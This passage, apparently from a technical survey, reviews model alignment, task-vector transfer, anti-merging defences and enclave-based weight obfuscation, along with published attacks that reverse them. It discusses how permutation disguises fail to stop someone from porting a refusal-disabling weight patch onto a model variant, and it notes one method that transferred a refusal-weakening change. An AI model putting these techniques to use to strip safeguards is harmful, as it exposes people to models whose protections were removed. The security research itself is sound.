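| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
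| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, embedding dimension only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, embedding dimension rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed the barrier for the image models but not for the text models. The text models' remaining barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.5 times as high as at the ends, compared with almost five times with weight matching alone. The extra training took only one-thirtieth as many passes through the data as the original training for the image models, and one-twentieth as many for the text models.

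Most of learned matching's improvement over weight matching came from small corrections to the rotation. Theus and colleagues found that the permutations of heads and feed-forward units were essentially the same in both alignments. Weight matching had therefore already found most of the alignment, even though these models shared no starting weights.

There is less evidence for full-size language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies symmetries to pairs of much larger models. But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes plain averaging of separately trained networks as typically catastrophic, whereas models fine-tuned from the same base model merge considerably better.

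### Moving a task vector to a different base

Merging tests whether two whole networks can be averaged, but an attacker with a weight patch needs one particular change to have the same effect on another model. A low barrier does not guarantee this, because it measures average loss on a broad set of examples, and a patch may depend on a few units that contribute little to that average. Behaviour that rarely appears in the test data, such as refusing dangerous requests, could change a great deal without affecting the barrier.

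*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* directly tests the transfer of patches. Its method, TransFusion, uses only permutations and needs no data. Earlier methods could mix rows from different attention heads, which breaks the model, so TransFusion first pairs whole heads and then reorders the dimensions within each pair. It compares heads by their singular values because reordering does not change them.

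The researchers fine-tuned one version of CLIP, a model that links images and text, on several image tasks. They then added the resulting task vectors to a second version that had the same architecture but was trained on a different dataset. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Task | Second model before the patch (% correct) | Patch added without alignment | Aligned with Git Re-Basin | Aligned with TransFusion |
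|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02 | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| House numbers | 45.97 | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42 | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| Textures | 47.50 | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |

Alignment made harmful patches slightly helpful but did not recover most of their original effect. On the first three tasks, fine-tuning had brought the original model well above 95 per cent, while the second model stayed below 55 per cent after receiving the aligned patch. Using ten labelled examples per class to adjust the patch's strength in each layer raised the gain on satellite images to 10 points. An unaligned patch adjusted in the same way gained almost 8 points there but still lost 16 on house numbers.

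Later methods use a little data and recover more. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) keeps only the parts of a task vector that point in a direction the new model's gradients support. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) and Theseus, the method in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, both move task vectors between models of different widths.

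Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, gave up moving the weights at all. Their method, ARIADNE, copies the effect of fine-tuning instead:

1. It runs the same sample inputs through the source model before and after fine-tuning, and through the untouched target model.
2. It finds the rotation that best lines up the activations of the two untouched models, block by block.
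3. It applies this rotation to the change in activations that fine-tuning caused in the source.
4. It calculates a change to one weight matrix in each target block that reproduces this effect as closely as possible.

ARIADNE used task vectors from a smaller vision transformer and ten batches of sample inputs to raise a larger one's average accuracy on eight tasks from 73.9 to 84.5 per cent. Theseus reached 75.6 per cent and the bilinear method 77.1. ARIADNE took 53 seconds, while the other two took about half an hour. Fine-tuning the larger model directly gives 94.6 per cent, about 10 points more than ARIADNE.

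The results for language models were uneven. ARIADNE transferred instruction-following from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to one with 1.5 billion, raising the larger model's average score on a standard test from 25.4 to 43.5 per cent. The two older methods reached about 32 per cent. On school mathematics problems, ARIADNE gained just over 1 point when transferring from a 1.5-billion-weight model to a 3-billion-weight one, while the older methods lost up to 1 point. ARIADNE also transferred a change that weakens refusals, but the older methods had little or no success with it.

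ARIADNE never has to work out how the source's weights were scrambled, which is its most important property for a developer of variants. If a rotation O changes the source's activations from S to SO, the best alignment changes from Q to OᵀQ, and (SO)(OᵀQ) = SQ. The method therefore calculates the same patch for the target whether or not somebody has rotated or reordered the source's embedding dimension. Weight matching is still better on an exact variant because it converts the patch without any loss. ARIADNE is useful to an attacker when the two models really are different.

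### The cost of making copies that differ enough

A developer who wants copies that resist alignment would have to train them separately for most of their training. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers split one training run into two. If the runs separated after the first 3 per cent of training for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, or after 20 per cent for ResNet50 on ImageNet, they ended in the same basin without any matching. Only earlier splits produced large barriers, so the developer would have to repeat at least 97 or 80 per cent of the training for each copy. The fractions for large language models could be quite different, but repeating even a tenth of their training for every recipient would be extremely expensive, whereas reordering a 7-billion-parameter model takes a few seconds.

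Even that expense would not rule out matching. Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting points and found that a single permutation aligned the two runs at every stage of training, and also aligned other networks in the same basins. One alignment would therefore probably keep working after the owners fine-tune their copies, as long as the copies stay in their basins.

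Separately trained copies would also behave differently from each other, so the developer would have to test the safety of each one. And training the copies separately would not stop anyone from rerunning a tampering recipe.

Generating the weights of different networks directly might take less computation than training each network. Gupta and colleagues trained a generator that produces hundreds of working networks within minutes. So far it has produced networks of about 100 million weights, a seventieth of the size of the smaller Llama models, and it needed 100 separately trained networks to learn from. For larger networks, it worked better when the researchers first aligned those examples to a single reference. Networks generated from aligned examples probably inherit the reference's ordering, which would make it easier to move a patch from one to another.

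## Experiments: symmetries used to stop model merging, and their reversal

Several research groups already use symmetries to defend models against merging, though not against tampering. They want to stop free-riders from downloading a fine-tuned model and merging it with another to get its skills without paying for the training. The usual merging method, task arithmetic, multiplies each fine-tuned model's task vector by a factor such as 0.3 and adds the results to the common base. The defender publishes a transformed copy of the model that works normally by itself but ruins a merge.

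Of all the experiments so far, these come closest to testing whether a weight patch made for one copy fits another, because they add up weight changes from models in different arrangements. They also exaggerate the damage. Let W be the base weights, τ the change from fine-tuning and P the secret transformation. A free-rider who subtracts the base from the protected weights gets

P(W + τ) − W = (PW − W) + Pτ

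The first term is the difference between the base and a scrambled version of itself, which is far larger than τ. In the three-unit network, suppose fine-tuning raises the first outgoing weight from 2 to 2.1, and the developer then swaps the first two units. The outgoing weights are now 3, 2.1 and −1. Subtracting the base's 2, 3 and −1 gives a task vector of 1, −0.9 and 0, although fine-tuning changed only one weight, by 0.1.

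Adding a patch Δ to a variant gives PW + Δ, an intact model with a small misplaced change. That model would probably keep working with its safeguards in place. In the experiments described earlier, unaligned task vectors lowered a second CLIP model's accuracy by between 0.15 and 22 percentage points, whereas merges with a protected model often do no better than guessing. The results after alignment are therefore more useful, because they show how completely an attacker can reverse the transformation.

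### Three defences

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) introduced the first defence of this type, PaRaMS. It permutes the feed-forward units and multiplies each internal dimension of an attention head by a random factor, which the connected matrix cancels. Any permutation would preserve the output, and PaRaMS uses the one that moves the weights furthest from the public base. Finding this permutation is the same linear assignment problem as in weight matching, with the goal reversed. Protecting ViT-B/32, the image part of a CLIP model, took 57 seconds.

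Wei and colleagues fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 on seven image tasks and merged them in pairs. The merge of the car-type and aerial-scene models scored 70.29 per cent on cars and 94.24 per cent on scenes. When PaRaMS protected the car model, the merge scored 0.51 per cent on cars and 2.13 per cent on scenes. On Llama 2, PaRaMS cut a merged model's accuracy at classifying emotions in text from 97.6 to 21.4 per cent. Accuracy fell less, from 96.1 to 52.7 per cent, when the free-rider merged only adapters, because the researchers could apply the scaling but not the permutation.

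Wang and colleagues' MergeLock inserts secret invertible matrices between query and key and between value and output, and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. Each matrix is the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a diagonal scaling. The resulting weights lie much further from the base model. For a model fine-tuned to recognise scenes, the average distance of the query and key matrices from the base was 0.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 with PaRaMS and 270.3 with MergeLock.

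In *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) combined a symmetry with a change to the model's structure. Their method, MergeBarrier, multiplies the query and key matrices by a shared orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection. Reversing the sign of every dimension would move the weights furthest, but an attacker could recover the originals by reversing the signs again, so MergeBarrier reverses only the directions in which the weights are largest. This may not hide much either, because an attacker could probably recompute the matrix from the protected file. As described, the matrix depends only on the weights and the number of directions reversed, and reversing a direction does not change which directions have the largest weights.

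In the feed-forward layers, MergeBarrier replaces the activation function with a polynomial and stores new coefficients in place of the second weight matrix. This changes the output slightly, so it is not a symmetry. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned for mathematics, scored 57.88 per cent on school problems with the defence and 58.76 per cent without it. Li and colleagues argue that recovering the original weights from the coefficients amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. But in the paper's formula, each set of coefficients is the original matrix with every column multiplied by one number. An attacker who has the base model could estimate those numbers by comparing columns, which looks much easier than solving learning with errors.

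The published formulas for all three methods omit the limits that rotary position embeddings place on how the query and key weights can be transformed. To keep Llama 2's output unchanged, the defender therefore has to choose from far fewer matrices than the formulas permit. CLIP models and GPT-2 don't have this restriction.

### The first attempts to reverse them

Wei and colleagues tested an attack on PaRaMS, their own defence. The attacker, who knows the method and has the public base model, solves the assignment problem again, this time to find the permutation that brings the weights closest to the base, and estimates the scaling factors by comparing query matrices. For a model that reads house numbers, merges with six other models averaged 84.13 per cent without protection, 7.12 per cent with it, and 80.32 per cent after the attack.

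The researchers point out that a free-rider would still have to know about the defence and solve an optimization problem. But that problem is the same size as the defender's, which took less than a minute to solve. They also set a random tenth of the protected weights to zero, which they call dropout. This lowered the model's own accuracy from 97.46 to 96.33 per cent, and the merged model's accuracy after the attack from 80.32 to 64.35 per cent.

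A slightly better attack would probably have recovered most of that loss. Reordering and rescaling don't change zeros, so the attacker can put the units back in order, see which weights were zeroed, and replace them with the base model's weights. This discards only a tenth of the fine-tuning. DARE, a common merging aid, discards up to 90 per cent of a task vector and scales up the rest, often with no loss.

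The same paper tests an attack that uses the protected model's outputs instead of its weights. The free-rider collects unlabelled images, has the protected model label them, and trains a fresh copy of the base on those labels. The new copy has no scrambling, and merging it gave 82.27 per cent. On ViT-B/32, the attack took an average of 3.8 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.6 hours for fine-tuning the base directly, which requires the training data but not the protected model.

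Wang and colleagues criticise PaRaMS for using operations that are easy to reverse, and their own measurements support the criticism. They merged every pair of eight ViT-B/32 models, with one of the two protected. These are the average accuracies:

| Defence | Merged directly (%) | Merged after alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | not applicable |
| PaRaMS | 10.2 | 84.9 |
| MergeLock | 5.7 | 10.9 |

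They conclude from the last row that alignment recovers only about 5 per cent of the original performance against MergeLock. But their alignment method could not have succeeded, because it allowed only rotations, whereas MergeLock's matrices also stretch the weights enormously. The best rotation reduced the distance of the query and key matrices only from 270.3 to 237.5. They also aligned the protected model with another fine-tuned model, although an attacker would have had the public base model. Aligning with any invertible matrix needs no more data and is a standard least-squares problem.

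Li and colleagues confirmed on language models that PaRaMS is easy to reverse. They merged two Llama 2 models, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one for mathematics. The merged model solved 62.17 per cent of school problems without protection and 59.60 per cent after the attacker undid PaRaMS. Against MergeBarrier, the attacker replaced the altered feed-forward weights with the base model's, and the merged model solved none of the problems.

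Most of MergeBarrier's protection came from its orthogonal matrices, which use a symmetry in the attention layers and which the attacker in these tests apparently left in place. Over all the merges tested, unprotected models scored 8.27 times as high as models with the full defence. Models with only the feed-forward change still scored 7.19 times as high as those with the full defence, so losing the fine-tuned feed-forward weights lowered the free-rider's accuracy by about 13 per cent. With only the orthogonal matrices, the figure fell to 3.79.

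### The Anchor-Guided Attack

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues published an attack on all three defences. Their attacker has the downloaded model and the public base but no training data, and does not know which defence, if any, the developer used. The attacker therefore applies the same treatment to every model before merging. This does not harm unprotected models. Eight fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models averaged 88.81 per cent on their own tasks both before and after the treatment.

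The attack works because τ is so small compared with W that the protected file is nearly a scrambled copy of the base. The attacker also has the unscrambled base. Guo and colleagues call the base an anchor, hence the attack's name.

The attack uses a different method for each type of layer:

- In the feed-forward layers, it matches the units with those of the base, and the margin theorem discussed earlier guarantees a perfect result if τ is small enough.
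- In the attention layers, it fits the protected weights to the base by least squares. It does this separately for the query, key, value and output matrices, without assuming that the secret changes to them are related.
- If MergeBarrier has altered the feed-forward layers, the attack puts the base's weights in their place and works only on the attention layers.

Guo and colleagues protected each model in turn, merged it with the unprotected models for the other tasks, and measured the merged model's accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over eight image tasks for ViT-B/32, and over tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming for the language model Qwen2-7B.

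| Defence | ViT-B/32, merged directly | ViT-B/32, after the attack | Qwen2-7B, merged directly | Qwen2-7B, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | – | 49.10 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 | 3.08 | 48.93 |
| PaRaMS with dropout | 5.50 | 64.98 | 3.07 | 47.79 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 | 2.26 | 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 | 15.80 | 47.09 |
| PaRaMS and MergeLock | 4.73 | 66.39 | – | – |
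| All three | 4.16 | 60.66 | – | – |

Against PaRaMS and MergeLock, the attack restored merged accuracy to within about one percentage point of its unprotected level. Combining the two defences gave no extra protection, because two symmetries applied in succession are still a symmetry. Against MergeBarrier, accuracy remained about six points short on images and two on language, because the attack gives up the fine-tuned feed-forward weights. More advanced merging methods gave similar results. With LOT Merging, for example, the attack raised the accuracy of a merge with a MergeLock-protected model from 4.85 to 78.36 per cent, compared with 79.16 per cent without protection.

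### Whether the attack recovers the attention weights

The least-squares step might return the base attention weights instead of the fine-tuned ones. Fitting a full square matrix does this, as the discussion of weight matching explained, whereas fitting one small matrix per head keeps nearly all of the fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues describe one fit for each of the four attention matrices, which are 768 by 768 in ViT-B/32, so their method would return the base weights. But they also call the equations overdetermined, meaning there are more equations than unknowns, which is true only if they fit each head separately.

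Their figures for PaRaMS and MergeLock don't settle the question. The secret matrix cancels out in both versions of the calculation, so the two defences would give nearly the same accuracy after the attack whichever version was used.

The MergeBarrier results are more informative, because there the attack also resets the feed-forward layers. If it had reset the attention layers as well, almost nothing of the protected model would have been left in the merge. On the larger image model, ViT-L/14, the merged models averaged 80.05 per cent on the protected tasks after the attack. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base alone averages 65.12 per cent on the same tasks. On traffic signs, the merged models scored 78.20 per cent and the base 50.55. The fine-tuned attention weights are the obvious source of the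 extra accuracy.

However, after the attack, the ViT-B/32 models with a tenth of their weights set to zero scored 88.88 per cent on their own tasks, slightly more than the untouched originals. This would be less surprising if undamaged base weights had replaced the damaged attention weights. A merge with the attention layers deliberately reset to the base would test this directly, but Guo and colleagues report none.

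A free-rider may not care about the answer, since the merged model works either way. The answer matters more for judging MergeLock, which transforms only the attention layers. If the attack replaces those layers, its success shows that the free-rider can do without the fine-tuning in them, not that anyone can recover it.

The doubt mostly does not apply when a developer distributes variants of one model. An unaltered variant contains no τ relative to another recipient's copy, so the protected weights are exactly PW. Both versions of the least-squares fit then return the exact inverse of the secret matrix, which an attacker needs to convert a patch.

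### Defences that change the trained weights

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, anchor-repulsive fine-tuning. Their attack relies on τ being small, so the defence makes τ larger. During fine-tuning, an added penalty pushes the attention weights away from the base until the distance reaches 5 per cent of the base's size. (The printed formula takes a minimum where the description calls for a maximum.) The defender then applies secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock.

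On ViT-B/32, protected models averaged 88.11 per cent accuracy on their own tasks, only slightly below the 88.81 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Merges with a protected model scored 4.63 per cent, and the Anchor-Guided Attack raised this only to 27.42 per cent. On ViT-L/14, the attack reached 29.26 per cent, less than half the accuracy of the base model without fine-tuning, so a free-rider would do better to leave the protected model out of the merge.

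It is less clear that the larger τ defeated the attack. When Guo and colleagues raised the required distance from 2 to 8 per cent of the base's size, accuracy after the attack fell only from 28.75 to 26.36 per cent. If the attack's error grew in step with τ, a fourfold increase should have lowered accuracy more. An attack that resets the attention layers to the base would give this flat result, because the remaining feed-forward layers had learned to work with quite different attention weights.

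There is no comparison with a merge of the repelled model without the secret matrices. If that merge also scored around 27 per cent, it would mean that the attack had undone the matrices completely and that the remaining damage came from merging a model that had moved so far from the others.

An attacker who knew about this defence would fit one matrix per head. In ViT-B/32, a head's matrix has 64 columns of 768 numbers, so the fit would remove about a twelfth of the squared size of a τ in a random direction. If τ were 5 per cent of the size of the base, this would cause an error of about 1.4 per cent of the base, comparable to an ordinary fine-tuning change. Guo and colleagues tested their defence only against the attack they had already built, so nobody yet knows whether it would withstand this one.

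MergeGuard, designed by Chen and colleagues, uses no symmetry. It first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the learned skill over many small changes. It then cancels a selected part of the task vector, avoiding the layers that matter most for accuracy. In tests on ViT-L/14, task arithmetic with a protected model gave an average accuracy of 40.26 per cent, compared with 84.47 per cent without protection. The merged model classified only 12.91 per cent of traffic signs correctly, far fewer than the base model.

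According to the abstract, protection lowers the model's performance by less than 1.5 per cent, but the average loss in the paper's own figures for eight image tasks is about 1.8 points, with losses of more than 4 points on cars and satellite images. Guo and colleagues measured a loss of 4.1 points on the same architecture. The two groups also got different results for PaRaMS. Task-arithmetic merges with a PaRaMS-protected ViT-L/14 model averaged about 63 per cent in Chen and colleagues' tests and 6 per cent in Guo and colleagues'. The strength of a defence before alignment evidently depends heavily on how the researchers implement it.

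Chen and colleagues tested two attacks designed for MergeGuard. One, Unmask, merges the models and then subtracts the protected model's weights, multiplied by the same factor λ that the merge used. With θ for the base, θ_d for the protected model and θ_f for the free-rider's, the result is

θ + λ(θ_d − θ) + λ(θ_f − θ) − λθ_d = (1 − λ)θ + λ(θ_f − θ)

The protected model drops out completely, so Unmask could not have recovered its skill whatever the defence. Its average of 64.64 per cent is close to the base's 65.12, as the formula would suggest. (It also recognised only 51.50 per cent of traffic signs, so the other models in a merge are unlikely to explain the 78.20 per cent that the Anchor-Guided Attack reached against MergeBarrier.)

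The other attack, GradErase, retrains the model while avoiding a direction in weight space that the attacker estimates from a little data. It reached 51.77 per cent, and Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a noisy estimate. The Anchor-Guided Attack did better, raising merged accuracy from 43.41 to 63.60 per cent on ViT-L/14, even though it was built to undo scrambling, which MergeGuard does not use. Its results ranged from 48.73 per cent on handwritten digits, where unprotected merges score 98.94, to 90.47 per cent on satellite images, where they score 93.76.

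Nobody has therefore tested either defence against a strong attack that targets its specific weaknesses. PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier all looked effective until somebody used the public base model to align the attention layers properly.

### Differences between merging and tampering

A free-rider has a harder task than someone who tampers with a variant, because the skill the free-rider wants exists only inside the scrambled file and has to be separated from the scrambling without being lost. A tamperer supplies their own patch and converts it to the variant's arrangement, without rearranging the variant's own weights. An error of 1 per cent in the estimated matrix therefore distorts the patch by about 1 per cent and damages nothing else.

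The merging papers also assume an attacker who won't spend much time or money. Wei and colleagues rule out training a new copy on the protected model's answers because it takes longer than fine-tuning the base model. Chen and colleagues exclude it because they assume a cost-sensitive free-rider. Those assumptions make sense for someone who merges models to save money, but someone determined to remove a model's safeguards might gladly spend a few hours training a new copy. They can also run a tampering recipe directly on the protected copy, since none of these defences was designed to stop further fine-tuning.

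The experiments measure ordinary skills such as recognising traffic signs or solving school problems. A merged model can lose a little of such a skill and still be useful. These accuracy figures don't show whether a patch that disables refusals would tolerate the same small errors.

Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning and MergeGuard would not separate the recipients' copies if the developer trained the model once and gave everyone those weights in different arrangements. Each copy would be far from the public base, but an attacker with two copies could still align them exactly. To separate the copies, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each recipient and push each copy in a different direction. That would take far less compute than training every copy from scratch, but the copies would remain easy to align, because a 5 per cent difference is tiny compared with the noise under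 which weight matching still works. The separate fine-tuning would therefore protect recipients only if patches worked less well on weights that have moved, which none of these experiments measured.

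## Attack studies: permuted weights whose key is kept in secure hardware

A developer who defends a model against merging has to publish a file that anyone can run, so the defense cannot rely on a secret key. Developers who install commercial models on customers' phones and computers can keep a key in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area in many processors that even the device's owner cannot read. The disguised weights can then stay in ordinary memory, while the enclave holds the information needed to correct the results.

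Keeping the key in secure hardware favours the defender more than an open-weight release does. The disguised weights don't have to work without the key, so the developer can also use changes that are not symmetries, such as added noise. If attackers can still recover the permutation, permuting the weights should protect even less in a file that runs without a key.

### Splitting the work between an enclave and a graphics processor

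Running the whole model inside the enclave would hide all the weights, but it can make the model up to 50 times slower (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, *No Privacy Left Outside*, 2023). Many designs therefore give the large matrix products to the graphics processor, which the attacker can observe. Let X be the input to a layer and W its secret weights. The enclave releases a disguised matrix W̃, the graphics processor computes XW̃, and the enclave converts the result into XW. If the disguise only reorders the columns, the enclave only has to put the result's columns back in order. The enclave also runs the small steps between matrix products, such as normalisation.

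The correction has to take much less computation than the product. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide W well, but the enclave would then have to multiply X by the whole noise matrix. That is as much work as computing XW directly, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Designers therefore use reordering, rescaling and noise with a simple structure.

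The attacker owns the device, records everything outside the enclave, and wants a surrogate, an independent model that performs about as well as the secret one. Most of the studies also give the attacker the public base model that the developer fine-tuned, and labelled examples equal to at most 1 per cent of the training data. They compare the surrogate with two baselines: an attacker with full access, who has the undisguised weights, and an attacker with no access, who can only train a public model on the labelled examples. All the designs are research prototypes, and the researchers attacked them in the laboratory using public models and data.

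### ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard

ShadowNet, an early design for image networks, adds random masks to a layer's units, called filters, and reorders them. For a layer with 64 filters, it creates 13 masks, adds one to each filter, places the masks alongside the filters, and shuffles all 77. The graphics processor multiplies the input by the masks as well, so the enclave only has to subtract the masks' outputs.

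With 13 masks for 64 filters, several filters must share a mask. Zhang and colleagues took every pair of vectors in the file and subtracted one from the other. If both vectors contain the same mask, it cancels and leaves the small numbers typical of trained weights. Otherwise the difference varies far more, because the masks had about 100 times the variance of the weights. Subtracting a mask from a masked filter that contains it gives the original filter. They then moved each recovered filter to the position of the most similar filter in the public model, which placed more than 95 per cent of them correctly.

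Zhang and colleagues finished by training the recovered model on labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate for a ResNet18 network scored 78.5 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent for an attacker with full access and 15.4 per cent for one with no access. The attack did much worse on an AlexNet network trained on another set of photographs, reaching 36.0 per cent against 76.6 for full access. On average over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the attack improved on no access by as much as full access did.

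The researchers blamed training a model first and deciding afterwards what to hide, because by then training on the private data has changed all the weights. Their own design, TEESlice, exposes only an unmodified public model and keeps small additions trained on the private data in the enclave, so the exposed weights contain no secret for an attacker to recover.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies reordering to language models, shuffling the embedding dimension differently in every layer. An ordinary model needs one order for all its layers, but the enclave allows different orders by rearranging each token's vector between layers. It also adds fresh random noise to some intermediate values before the graphics processor multiplies them, so that an observer can't work out the new order by comparing inputs and outputs.

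Li and colleagues argued that an attacker cannot recover the weights because the chance of guessing a layer's permutation is 1 in d!, where d is 4,096 for Llama. This counts the possible orders but leaves open whether the weights reveal the right one. In their tests, attackers trained surrogates from the disguised weights of five models, the largest of which was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The Llama 2 surrogate solved 0.47 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.68 per cent for full access and 1.04 per cent for no access. In another test, attackers who knew the design replaced the layer before each rearrangement and trained the replacement, which raised the score to 5.29 per cent. No attacker compared the disguised weights with those of the public base model.

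Building the noise from a small precomputed set saves the enclave time but can introduce a separate weakness. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker can then recover the permutations without a public base model.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

In 2025 Pengli Wang and colleagues published ArrowMatch, an attack on designs that reorder and rescale weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Reordering changes a column vector's position in the weight matrix and rescaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction only slightly, so the attacker can pair each disguised column with the public column that points in the most similar direction. Labelled answers from the protected model then help the attacker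 adjust the lengths. Wang's group found that five widely used designs left directions exposed.

The same group proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions. It rescales each column, adds a different multiple of one shared secret vector, and then shuffles the columns. The enclave can remove the addition with little computation, because it only has to multiply the input by one vector.

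The three-unit network shows why this stops direct matching. Its units have weights (1, 2, 2), (1, −1, 3) and (2, 1, −1). If the shared vector is (0, 0, 1) and the defender adds 10, −20 and 15 times that vector to the units, respectively, the disguised units are (1, 2, 12), (1, −1, −17) and (2, 1, 14). Matching by direction now confuses the second and third units because the added numbers dominate.

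But the example also shows how to remove the mask. The third numbers range from −17 to 14, while the others stay between −1 and 2, so the mask's direction is easy to see. Ignoring the third number leaves (1, 2), (1, −1) and (2, 1), which exactly match the first two numbers of the original units. A column in a real model has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so losing one direction hardly affects the matching.

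ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving learning with errors, the same hard problem that MergeBarrier's designers invoked for their anti-merging method. Liu and colleagues reject this argument. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but ArrowCloak's designers only rewrote its equation in a similar form. Their conversion to whole numbers leaves one side of the equation too large by the rounding scale. Learning with errors requires random matrices and independent errors, but ArrowCloak's matrices and errors come from the same trained weights.

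### ArrowRevelio

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, a practical attack on ArrowCloak. It needs only the disguised weights and the exact public model that the developer fine-tuned, with no labelled data and no access to the protected model's answers. It has four steps:

1. It subtracts the average column and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the disguised columns vary most. This is almost exactly the mask's direction.
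2. It removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. It scores every pair of columns by cosine similarity and solves the linear assignment problem.
4. For each matched pair, it estimates the scale and the amount of mask by least squares, then undoes both.

The mask is easy to find because it has to be large enough to hide the weights. In the three classification models examined in detail, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put between 99.92 and 100 per cent of columns in their correct positions. The whole attack on BERT-base, a small language model, took 11.5 seconds.

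| Model and task | Secret model (%) | Reconstructed model (%) | Matching outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 classes | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT-base, positive or negative reviews | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.61 | 87.58 | 98.35 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the fourth gives the overlap with the correct outline. The other two tests used an image generator. The attack recovered all the column positions to within rounding. In six example emoji pictures, the reconstructed model drew the same main subjects as the original, with different details.

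A defender could use more than one mask direction. With 512 directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, the reconstructed model agreed with the secret one on only 48 per cent of reviews, no better than guessing between two answers. But correcting for that many directions would take the enclave about as much arithmetic as computing all the protected matrix products itself, which defeats the purpose of using the graphics processor.

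Even then, the attack placed 99.98 per cent of the columns correctly. But it could no longer copy the model, because its least-squares step returns the base model's weights in every direction the mask covers. With 512 directions masked, the attack loses the fine-tuning in two-thirds of the space, but the remaining 256 dimensions are more than enough to tell the columns apart.

This difference matters for tampering, because someone who already has a weight patch doesn't need to recover the secret weights. Suppose the disguised matrix is (W + L)DΠ, where L is the mask, D the rescaling and Π the reordering. An attacker who has worked out D and Π can add a patch Δ in the form ΔDΠ. For an input X, the graphics processor then returns X(W + Δ + L)DΠ. The enclave's usual correction would turn this into X(W + Δ), so the patch would work without the attacker learning W. Liu and colleagues assumed an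 attacker who copies the model without altering its computation, so they did not test this. Some designs check the graphics processor's results for tampering, but Saini and colleagues found a way round the checks in two of them.

ArrowRevelio depends heavily on having the right base model as its reference. When Liu and colleagues instead used a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained from scratch, the attack placed 0.09 per cent of the columns correctly, and the reconstructed model's accuracy fell to 51.83 per cent. This doesn't rule out using a separately trained model as a reference, because ArrowRevelio compares columns directly, without first aligning the two models' embedding dimensions as methods for merging separately trained transformers do. An attacker can tell when the reference is wrong from the gap in cosine similarity between the best and second-best match for each column,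 which averaged 0.80 with the right reference and 0.01 with the wrong one.

### Collapse

Zhou and colleagues looked for a weakness common to the whole family of designs. In September 2026 they showed that seven published methods disguise weights using only four building blocks:

- Reordering (Π) moves columns to different positions.
- Rescaling (D) multiplies each column by a number.
- A sparse mask (S) changes a small fraction of the individual weights.
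- A low-rank mask (L) adds noise that lies in only a few directions.

They proved that any efficient combination of the four, in any order and with any number of repetitions, can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Applying more rounds of the same operations therefore gives a defender nothing beyond what this formula already covers. None of the four operations hides the directions of the columns. Reordering and rescaling never mix two columns, a sparse mask leaves most numbers in each column unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of the available dimensions.

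The Collapse attack uses the public base model, the usual 1 per cent of labelled data, and at least four differently disguised views of the same weights. These views are available because many designs change the key regularly. To line up two views, the attack counts the independent directions in a set of columns. Suppose each view's mask has two directions, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each view. If both sets come from the same 32 secret columns, the 64 vectors together span 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 dimensions. If one column differs, they span 37. The attacker can therefore swap columns until the count falls to 36, then use similar tests to match them one by one.

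Collapse compares the aligned views to find the low-rank masks, then subtracts them. It matches the columns to those of the base model by direction and estimates which weights the sparse mask changed. Finally, it fine-tunes the result on the labelled data. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

| Design | Building blocks | Disguised weights used directly (%) | After Collapse (%) |
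|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 39.61 | 90.54 |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 41.07 | 90.63 |
| TSQP | Rescaling | 40.46 | 90.53 |
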